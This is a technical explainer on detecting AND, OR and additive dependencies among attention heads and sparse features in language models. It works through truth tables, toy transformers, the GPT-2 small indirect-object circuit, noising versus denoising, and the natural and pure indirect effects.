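# Detecting AND and OR dependencies among attention heads and features in language models

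## Attention heads, circuits and how they are tested by intervention

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these predictions from the network's internal parts, usually by disabling a part and measuring how much worse the model does at some task. Dependencies between parts complicate this measurement. Some parts matter only together, so disabling any one of them hurts performance as much as disabling them all. Such a group is called an AND gate. In an OR gate, any one of the parts is enough, and the model fails at the task only when all of them are disabled. Both names come from digital logic. Researchers have applied them mostly to attention heads, which move information from word to word, and more recently to smaller units called sparse features.

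### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position. Every layer computes something from the running total and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

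Each layer contains two kinds of part. An attention head moves information between positions. At a given position it computes a query, compares the query with a key from that position and each earlier one, and turns the matches into attention weights that sum to one. It then averages the positions' value vectors by those weights and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. If x is the stream on entering a layer, h₁ to h_H are the layer's heads and m is its MLP, the stream on leaving the layer is

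x′ = x + a + m(x + a), where a = h₁(x) + … + h_H(x).

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix to produce logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The outputs of heads add, but their effects on the answer may not, because the attention weights, MLPs and rescaling steps are nonlinear functions of the sum. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a component cannot interact with the rest of the model where the later layers are affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant. AND and OR gates therefore need a nonlinearity somewhere downstream. A "component" here is any part that an experimenter can intervene on separately: a head, an MLP layer, a sparse feature, or the connection between two parts.

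### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on gates comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task because it is ordinary English and can be solved by a short procedure: collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In this example, Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S), whose first and second occurrences are labelled S1 and S2.

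The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The model was GPT-2 small, from 2019, which has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means overwriting its output during a run so that it stops carrying information about the task. Many papers call this a knockout. The simplest method, zero ablation, replaces the output with zeros. But zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on a component's average output as a sort of constant. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suspected this was why.

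They used mean ablation instead, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Averaging keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies. Their reference prompts, called p_ABC, followed the same templates but used three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". A head's average over these prompts still reflects that the head is processing a name, but it no longer identifies the name or marks any name as repeated. They averaged each template separately because the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

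The replacement value can also come from a specific counterfactual prompt, usually called the corrupted prompt. Ablation is then a case of activation patching, the general technique of copying an activation from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter picks two similar prompts on which the model behaves differently, runs the model on one, and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the other prompt, overwriting a chosen component's activation with the saved value, and checks how the output changes. A sweep repeats this for every component of interest.

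The copying can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a run on the clean prompt to test whether the behaviour depends on the component. Denoising puts a clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt to test whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. The two methods can give different results for the same head. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for measuring importance.

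Either way, the result reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping Mary and John throughout the sentence changes which name is correct but still leaves one name repeated. Using three unrelated names instead also removes the repetition, so the test also reveals components that detect it.

### Measuring the output

Three measures are in common use, here in the form that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give them, with the IOI names filled in:

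- Logit difference: LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John).
- Probability: P(Mary), the softmax probability of the right answer.
- KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence): the sum, over every token t in the vocabulary, of P_clean(t) × ln[P_clean(t) / P(t)], where P_clean is the model's output on the clean prompt and P its output in the run under test. It is zero when the two distributions match.

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. A difference of that size makes Mary about 35 (e^3.56) times as probable as John. For patching experiments, Zhang and Nanda rescale the measure to (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted), which typically ranges from 0 (no better than the corrupted run) to 1 (full recovery).

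The choice of measure affects whether damages add up, where damage is the fall in the measure when a set of components is ablated. Suppose that only two answers are possible, the intact model has a logit difference of 4, and ablating either of two heads reduces it by 2. If ablating both reduces it by 4, the heads are exactly additive in logits. But the probability of the right answer falls from 0.98 to 0.88 when either head is ablated, and to 0.50 when both are. Each single damage is 0.10 and the joint damage is 0.48, more than twice the sum of the single damages. On the probability scale, two independent heads therefore appear to compensate for each other's loss.

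Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference partly because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream, whereas the same gain of 2 in a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty. However, a patch that only damages the model can lower the logit of the wrong name and so look like an improvement. KL divergence captures every change in the output, including changes unrelated to Mary or John.

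### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A model can be described as a graph whose nodes are its components, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds another. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out a particular task. To run the circuit alone, the experimenter ablates everything outside it.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit run in this way reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. Completeness is whether the circuit contains every component that supports the behaviour, including those that take over when others fail. If a model has two identical mechanisms and either can produce the behaviour alone, a circuit containing only one of them is faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues test for completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model and checking that the two still perform alike. Chen, Yang and colleagues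 (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, follow later work in using a test that needs less computation. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether the behaviour disappears.

### The head groups of the IOI circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues published for GPT-2 small has 26 heads in seven groups. A label such as 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

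| Group | Heads | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the token that followed the earlier occurrence |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
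| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to a name and copy it to the output |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take on the copying when the name movers are gone |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its score |

In the example sentence, the computation starts at "went", the token after the first "John", where the previous-token heads record that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to "went" by matching the record stored there. Both groups then record that the name has already occurred, and where.

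At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads read that signal from the second "John" and pass it to the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to either "John". The name movers put most of their attention on "Mary" (0.59 on average across the test sentences) and copy that name to the output. The negative name movers make "Mary" less likely, and Wang and colleagues guess that these heads may limit the loss from confident mistakes.

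The S-inhibition heads pass on the identity and position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs with one or both of these altered, and found that the logit difference was close to 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal), where each signal is +1 when intact and −1 when reversed. The mean error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Position has more than twice the effect of identity, and the two effects nearly add, so this part of the circuit does not behave like an AND or OR gate.

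Wang and colleagues call heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have blurred attention patterns, "fuzzy" members of their groups. Which heads an experiment detects depends on the corrupted prompt. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by noising with three unrelated names, induction head 5.5 came second. When they swapped the two names instead, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26.

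### GPT-2 small as the reference case

The circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when run alone under mean ablation, a shortfall of 0.46. That figure depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues kept the same 26 heads but patched the others, at all positions, with values from individual three-name prompts, and the logit difference fell by 1.44. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes of method often shift the faithfulness score considerably for IOI and two other circuits.

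Even so, GPT-2 small on IOI remains the main test case. Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit by hand, tracing it backwards from the output with path patching, which alters only the connection between two chosen components. They found the backup name movers by knocking out whole groups of heads at once. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, and note that group knockouts have since become uncommon.

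Recent work still relies on IOI. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses it as one of its circuit-finding tasks. *IBCircuit* (2026) proposes a new way of finding circuits and tests it mainly on GPT-2 to allow comparison with earlier results. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the published IOI head groups as its reference circuit. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses them as an outside check on results from models about a hundred times larger, because other researchers had already assigned the heads their roles.

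This reliance on one circuit limits how far the findings generalise. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the sentences come from a handful of templates. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that drive its output do not attend to the two names at all. Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn against assuming that other models and tasks have such clear functional groups. The circuit is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case and found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, out of 3.56.

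The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Knocking out these layers one at a time did little harm, except for the first. Knocking out the other eleven together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model on average favoured the wrong name. Removing components together can therefore reveal effects that removing them one at a time does not.

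## What makes a set of components an AND gate or an OR gate

To determine how components depend on each other, an experimenter needs to measure the model's performance under every combination of intact and ablated components. Comparing single and joint knockouts, as with GPT-2 small's MLP layers, is not enough by itself. Let v(S) be the performance when the components in S are intact, the rest of the group under study is ablated, and everything outside the group runs as usual. For two components, A and B, v has four values.

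### Truth tables for two components

In the ideal case, performance is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the values form a truth table. Two additive components contribute fixed amounts, a and b.

| Intact | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | a |
| B only | 0 | 1 | b |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | a + b |

The damage from an ablation is the value in the bottom row minus the value in the row for whatever remains intact. In the AND column, the damage is 1 whether A, B or both are ablated. In the OR column, the damage is 0 for ablating either component alone and 1 for ablating both. In the additive column, the damage from ablating both is the sum of the damages from ablating each alone.

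Real measurements rarely give exact zeros and ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing one input of an OR gate may still change the output slightly, and they treat such changes as negligible. A graded definition avoids that judgement by asking whether a component contributes more or less when the other is intact. The pair is AND-like if

v(A,B) − v(B) > v(A) − v(neither),

The pair is OR-like if the left side is smaller, and additive if the two sides are equal. The gap between the sides is the size of the pairwise interaction.

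Backup head 10.2 in GPT-2 small is OR-like in this sense. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating it lowers the logit difference by 0.05 when the name movers are intact and by 0.31 when they are ablated. The second effect is six times as large, but it is still small compared with a normal logit difference of about 3.5, so the head is far from an ideal OR gate. The four values are more informative than the gate's name because the name doesn't show how close the components are to the ideal.

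### A toy transformer with all three relations

Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which every value can be calculated by hand. It has two attention heads and a residual stream that holds a single number. The input is zero, so each head outputs only its bias, which is a constant. A final unit receives x, the sum of the two outputs, and applies a function based on ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Ablation here means zero ablation.

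For the AND and OR gates, heads A and B each have a bias of 1. The AND unit computes ReLU(x − 1) and the OR unit computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). For the additive pair, head A has a bias of 1 and head B a bias of 1.5, and the unit computes ReLU(x).

| Intact | AND unit | OR unit | Additive unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 0) = 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 |
| A only | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 |
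| B only | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1.5) = 1.5 |
| A and B | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 2) = 1 | ReLU(2.5) = 2.5 |

The AND and OR versions have identical heads and differ only in the unit that receives the heads' outputs. The AND unit has a threshold, so it stays at zero until the sum of those outputs exceeds 1. The OR unit saturates when the sum reaches 1, so more input doesn't raise its output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a smoother version of saturation, which produces a graded OR. Two neurons each raise a third neuron's activation almost to its ceiling, so together they raise it only slightly further.

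The strength of the heads matters as much as the receiving unit. If both biases are 0.5 instead of 1, the OR unit outputs 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in the four rows, so the heads are exactly additive. If both biases are 2, the AND unit outputs 0, 1, 1 and 3, which is still AND-like, but one head alone now produces a third of the full output.

The truth table also depends on the value that replaces an ablated head's output. Suppose that this value is 0.5 instead of zero, as it might be under mean ablation, and that the biases are back at 1. With one head ablated, the sum is 1.5 and the AND unit outputs 0.5. With both ablated, the sum is 1 and the unit outputs 0, so the AND gate now looks additive. The OR unit outputs 1 in all four rows, so ablation appears to do no damage. A truth table therefore describes the components under a particular ablation method and on particular prompts.

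### Presence and absence

Whether a set of components counts as an AND gate or an OR gate depends on whether the experimenter tabulates success or failure. If success needs both A and B, the absence of either causes failure, so an AND gate for success is an OR gate for failure. By De Morgan's laws, an OR gate for success is likewise an AND gate for failure, because failure then requires both A and B to be missing. Here the names always describe what success needs.

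The direction of patching matters because an AND gate requires all of its components to work, while an OR gate requires only one. Noising corrupts components in a working run, and corrupting just one is enough to break an AND gate. Denoising repairs components in a failing run, so it can restore an OR gate with a single repair.

### Larger groups

A group of n components has 2ⁿ combinations, so the full table quickly becomes too large to work with. Two shorter lists can replace it: the minimal sufficient sets and the minimal breaking sets. A minimal sufficient set produces success on its own, and no smaller set within it does. A minimal breaking set causes failure when ablated, and no smaller set within it does.

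Suppose a group of three components succeeds whenever C is intact or both A and B are. Five of the eight possible combinations of intact components succeed: {C}, {A,B}, {A,C}, {B,C} and {A,B,C}. The minimal sufficient sets are {A,B} and {C}, since each of the other three contains at least one of them. The group fails when only A, only B or nothing is intact, that is, after ablating {B,C}, {A,C} or all three. The minimal breaking sets are therefore {A,C} and {B,C}.

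Either list can be worked out from the other. A breaking set must include at least one member of every sufficient set, because otherwise a sufficient set would remain intact. Choosing one component from {A,B} and one from {C} gives the two breaking sets, {A,C} and {B,C}. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove a related result, that the smallest set with a member of every breaking set is also the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour. They use this to find small circuits in image classifiers. Finding the smallest such set is an NP-complete problem, but modern solvers can often do it in practice.

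A pure AND gate of n components has one minimal sufficient set, containing all n, and n breaking sets of one component each. A pure OR gate has n minimal sufficient sets of one component each and one breaking set containing all n. In mixed groups, the relation between two components depends on the state of the others. In the example above, A and B form an AND gate when C is ablated, but ablating either or both has no effect when C is intact. A and C form an OR gate only when B is intact.

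Both lists require a yes-or-no definition of success, and the cutoff can make an additive pair look like a gate. The additive pair in the toy transformer outputs 1 with A alone, 1.5 with B alone and 2.5 with both. It counts as an AND gate if success means an output of at least 2, and as an OR gate if success means at least 1. With a cutoff of 1.2, A appears irrelevant because B alone determines success. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that discrete measures can make one contributor among many look decisive because it happens to push the model over the threshold.

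### Thresholds

Some groups need a certain number of working components, no matter which ones. Suppose that a third head, C, also with a bias of 1, feeds the toy AND unit, and that the unit's output cannot exceed 1. Any two heads are now enough, so ablating one head does not change the output, while ablating any two causes complete failure. A and B form an OR gate while C is intact and an AND gate when C is ablated. Without the cap, A and B would be additive while C is intact, and the output would be 0 with neither working, 1 with either one and 2 with both.

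When any k of n components are enough, every set of k is a minimal sufficient set and every set of n − k + 1 is a minimal breaking set. AND is the case k = n, and OR is the case k = 1. For values of k in between, whether a pair is an AND or an OR gate depends on how many of the other components are intact.

### Components that suppress others

The two lists determine the whole table only if restoring a component never makes performance worse. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity, and their result depends on it. Monotonicity fails when one component suppresses another. If success requires A to be present and B to be absent, performance is 1 with A alone and 0 in the other three rows, so {A} is sufficient but the larger set {A,B} is not.

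The graded definition classifies this pair as OR-like because A contributes 1 when B is ablated and nothing when B is intact, yet B cannot substitute for A. The same thing happens in GPT-2 small, where Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by negative name movers 10.7 (from 1.25 to 0.62) and 11.10 (from 0.83 to 0.41). All eight pairings of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have the sign of an OR gate, although the two kinds of head have opposite effects on the answer.

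Hadad and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which ablating a second component undoes the damage from ablating the first. Their toy network combines its components' outputs by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. One component outputs the correct answer, and two others output identical copies of an irrelevant signal, which cancel. Ablating one copy leaves the other uncancelled and makes the output wrong on some inputs. Ablating both makes the output correct again, so each copy is necessary only while the other is present.

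A similar but less extreme pattern appears when Vaidvanathan and colleagues divide GPT-2 small's 144 heads into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the other 118. Ablating the 118 lowers the logit difference by 1.44, ablating the 26 lowers it by 4.75, and ablating all 144 lowers it by only 3.68. The joint damage is less than the sum of the separate damages, as in an AND gate. However, once one part of an AND gate has failed, ablating the other makes no difference, whereas ablating the 118 heads after the 26 raises the logit difference by 1.08. The 118 heads help when the circuit is intact and push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. The joint ablation did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the pattern is not an artefact of averaging.

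### Gates that disappear at the output

So far v has measured the model's final performance. Chen and colleagues instead define a gate at a receiving node, which takes input from the other components. For example, C is the receiver of an AND gate if C = A AND B. For their analysis, they assume that C connects directly to the output, because further gates in between would make each gate's effect hard to isolate.

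Suppose that component C depends on both A and B, and that another component, D, can replace C. The model then succeeds if A and B are both intact or if D is. While D is intact, ablating A or B changes C's activation but not the answer. Measuring C's activation therefore reveals an AND gate, but measuring the logit difference shows no effect.

Mueller discusses this as a general problem with tracing causes through a network. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In the standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, a hiker ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive.

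A real example comes from Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study used sparse features, which are units that a separately trained network extracts from the model's activations, to trace how the model continues numbered lists. The study kept only features that affected the final output, and one important feature in layer 3 appeared to have no inputs. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the final output, and found earlier features that respond to particular numbers, to lists of numbers and to increasing sequences. Mueller concludes that the layer-3 feature combines number detectors with list detectors. That suggests an AND gate, but confirming it would require ablating both kinds of detector, separately and together.

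Conversely, the output measure can create a gate that exists at no receiving node, as probability does for two heads that add in logits.

### The same table from different mechanisms

If the four values in a truth table follow the AND pattern, the model needs both components to perform the task. This conclusion applies only to the prompts, ablation method and measure used, and to the state of the remaining components during the test. The table does not show how the two components interact, whether one feeds into the other, or whether they do similar work.

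Mueller distinguishes two mechanisms that produce the OR pattern. In overdetermination, both components are active and either would be enough, like two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. In preemption, one component produces the effect and prevents the other from contributing, like a rock that breaks the bottle before the second rock arrives. Backup heads are cases of preemption. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model, and that when components have the same effect, their contributions usually add together.

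The AND pattern is also ambiguous, because a serial chain can produce it. In such a chain, A sends a signal to B, and B passes it to the output. Ablating either one stops the signal from reaching the output, so the truth table matches an AND gate's even though no component computes "A and B". In a true conjunction, A and B separately feed a third component, C, which responds only when both signals arrive. Below, we call this arrangement a junction.

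Heimersheim and Nanda count a later head that depends on an earlier one as an AND structure, and the term is often used in this wider sense. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head that supplies its information. Every interaction had the sign of an AND gate, and the values ranged from −0.004 to −0.503. Either a chain or a junction could produce these values.

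Normally, an intact B recomputes its output from whatever it now receives. If the experimenter instead holds B at its output from the clean run, the two mechanisms give different results.

| Intact | Chain, B recomputed | Chain, B held at clean output | Junction, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A chain and a junction differ only in the third row, where A is ablated and B keeps its clean output. In a chain, that output already contains A's signal, so the model still succeeds. In a junction, A's signal has to reach C by its own route, so B's clean output does not replace it and the model fails.

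### Separating a chain from a junction by path patching

Path patching turns this idea into a general test of connections. To measure head A's direct effect on a chosen receiver, Wang and colleagues run the model on the original prompt but replace A's output with its value from another prompt. They hold every other head at its original output and record what the receiver would compute. They then run the original prompt again, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and measure the change in logit difference. Because the other heads are held fixed, A's altered output cannot reach the receiver through any of them.

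In a chain, the path from A to B has an effect and the direct path from A to the output has none. In a junction, A and B each have a direct path to C, and the path from A to B is unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a mixed case in which A affects C directly while B reads A's output and boosts or cancels the signal. Patching whole components does not distinguish this case from a chain, but path patching does, because it reveals the direct connection from A to C.

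*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to whole paths. It rewrites the model so that every component with several receivers has a separate copy for each receiver. The experimenter can then corrupt one path through a component and leave its other paths clean.

In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Noising the head, the neuron or the initial vector for "Peace" breaks the behaviour, so every pair among the three has the AND pattern. But the head and the neuron form a chain, while the head's output and the "Peace" vector form a true conjunction at the neuron. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. Denoising the head alone does not, because the neuron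 still does not receive "Peace". Denoising only the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron also restores the answer.

Path patching alone can't establish that C computes a conjunction. In Wang and colleagues' version, the MLP layers recompute their outputs, so a path that counts as direct may run through an MLP, and that MLP may compute the conjunction. Finding two paths that meet at C also doesn't show what C does with them. For example, all three versions of the toy transformer have two heads feeding one unit, and they differ only in the unit's function and the size of one bias. To establish that C computes a conjunction, an experimenter must also ablate the two connections into C, separately and together, and measure C's output each time.

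## What patching one component at a time can and cannot detect

Ablating a suspected gate's inputs separately and together takes many runs and requires some idea of which inputs to test, so most studies begin by patching one component at a time. Which gates this finds depends on the direction of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a hypothetical circuit in which A and B feed C, and only C connects to the output.

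### Noising and denoising on each gate

Suppose that C = A AND B. C needs both inputs, so the model loses the right answer when either A or B is noised. Noising C has the same effect, so noising one component at a time finds all three. Denoising starts from the corrupted run, so restoring only A or only B leaves the other input corrupted and the output does not change. Only denoising C restores the answer.

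Now suppose that C = A OR B. Noising A or B alone doesn't change the answer, because the other input stays clean and is enough for C. Only noising C changes it. Denoising any one of the three restores the answer, so this time denoising finds all three components and noising finds only C.

Nanda had already made the same point briefly in *Attribution Patching* (2023), which calls noising "resample ablation" and denoising "causal tracing". Chen and colleagues also consider additive heads, which both noising and denoising detect. In their toy transformer, two such heads contribute 1 and 1.5. Noising the first head lowers the output from 2.5 to 1.5, and denoising it raises the output from 0 to 1.

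In real OR gates, one component usually compensates only partly for the loss of another, so noising is more useful than the ideal case suggests. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components compensated for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution, and the remaining 30% can still be large enough to notice.

Denoising one component at a time misses the inputs of an AND junction but can find both members of a simple serial chain, even though the two have the same truth table. In a chain where A feeds B, denoising A restores the answer because B can recompute its output from A's clean signal. In the truth table, by contrast, B stays ablated in the row where only A is intact. Denoising B also restores the answer, because B's clean output already contains A's signal.

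Denoising a late component can also fail to reveal the earlier components it depends on. Its clean activation was computed from their clean outputs, so patching it alone may restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a successful denoising patch identifies a cross-section of the circuit, which may leave out much of the rest.

Researchers often describe noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does. More precisely, noising tests whether a component is necessary when everything else starts out clean, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient when everything else starts out corrupted. Nanda warns that in a model with redundant parts, noising may make every component look unnecessary, even if they matter a great deal together.

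Mueller traces the problem to a theory of causation that interpretability research tends to assume. Under the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 definition, one event causally depends on another if the first would happen if the second did, and would not happen if the second did not. Each input of an intact OR gate can produce the effect, but neither meets the second condition, because the effect would still happen without it. Lewis later noted that this kind of dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

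### The natural and pure indirect effects

Vaidvanathan and colleagues express the difference between noising and denoising as a single quantity. They use causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for dividing a cause's total effect among the routes by which it reaches an outcome. In patching, the cause is the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. One route to the output runs through the component being tested, and the others bypass it. For an attention head in GPT-2, those other routes are the residual stream entering the head's layer and the outputs of the other heads in that layer.

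Let Y(bypass, head) be the model's performance, with each of the two inputs either clean or corrupted. Later layers recompute their outputs as usual. The definitions are then:

- Natural indirect effect (NIE) = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted). This is the loss from noising the head.
- Pure indirect effect (PIE) = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted). This is the gain from denoising the head.
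- Interaction (INT) = NIE − PIE. This is the amount by which the head's effect grows when the rest of the model changes from corrupted to clean.

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. Treating the rest of the model as the head's partner in a two-part gate gives these values:

| Quantity | AND | OR | Two equal additive halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(clean, clean) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(clean, corrupted) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
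| Y(corrupted, clean) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y(corrupted, corrupted) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NIE | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| PIE | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| INT | +1 | −1 | 0 |

NIE and PIE correspond to the two sides of the graded definition of a gate. A head is AND-like with respect to the rest of the model when noising it has a larger effect than denoising it, and OR-like when denoising it has the larger effect. INT has the opposite sign to the pairwise interaction, which is the joint damage minus the sum of the two separate damages. An ideal AND gate has a pairwise interaction of 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 and an INT of +1.

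The same four runs are also enough to split the whole gap between the clean and corrupted outputs into PIE + INT + the pure direct effect, which is the gain from making everything except the head clean. In the OR gate, making only the head clean recovers the full point, and so does making only the rest of the model clean. PIE and the pure direct effect therefore both count the same point, and the INT of −1 corrects for this, giving 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

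The names vary between fields and papers. Judea Pearl introduced the natural indirect effect (NIE) in 2001 and defined it with the rest of the system at its baseline, which is called PIE here. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a later convention from epidemiology because it uses NIE for the result of noising, the more common experiment.

### What makes the interaction large or small

A simple case shows where INT comes from. Suppose that the later layers square the sum of their inputs, and that both inputs are zero in the corrupted run. In the clean run, the head contributes h and the bypass contributes r. The four outputs are then (r + h)², r², h² and 0, so

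INT = (r + h)² − r² − h² + 0 = 2rh.

Doubling either contribution doubles INT. The factor of 2 in INT is the second derivative of the squaring function, which measures its curvature. If the later layers are affine, their curvature is zero, so INT is zero.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this result:

|INT| ≤ (change in the head's output) × (change in the bypass) × (maximum downstream curvature).

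The changes are the distances between the clean and corrupted activations. The curvature is that of the function that maps the residual stream to the performance measure, within the region bounded by the stream's values in the four runs. INT stays small when the prompts are very similar, unless the curvature is extreme. The formula sets only an upper limit on INT, so very different prompts don't necessarily make it large. INT is also zero when the effects of the head and the bypass add together, even if each effect is nonlinear.

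One experiment tested the role of distance by gradually moving the patched activation of each of six heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit from its clean value to its corrupted value. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. INT became negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6, so its sign depended on the head's role.

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance and can use it to grade circuit-finding methods. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs from InterpBench, a collection of test models, and found almost no interactions in most of them. In 99 programs, INT was below 0.00001 in absolute value for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

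The Tracr compiler stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with another variable that the corruption also changes, for example by comparing two counts. A method that ignores interactions can therefore score well on most of these programs and still fail on a trained language model.

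### How much the two rankings differ

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by NIE and by PIE, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They patched every head exactly instead of using a faster approximation. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

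The correlation was similar, at 0.513, for the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Agreement was even weaker in larger models, where the correlation fell to 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

NIE and PIE can rank heads differently even when the prompts are similar. In 2020, Vig and colleagues found that the two were nearly equal across heads in a test of gender bias, and assumed there was no interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute that result to a corruption that changed only one pronoun. But on the gender-bias task they took from the earlier study, the correlation between NIE and PIE was only 0.603.

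A low correlation can also exaggerate the practical problem, because it weights every head equally. In the IOI experiment with unrelated names, the heads ranked 33rd to 128th by NIE, two thirds of the total, all had effects between +0.045 and −0.024 on the logit difference, so changes in their order matter little.

However, the important heads also change rank. The values below are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, each with a normal IOI sentence and a version in the same template with three unrelated names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used individual corrupted prompts because PIE and INT are undefined under mean ablation, which uses an average activation that no prompt produces. Ranks run from the most helpful head to the most harmful.

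| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | +1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
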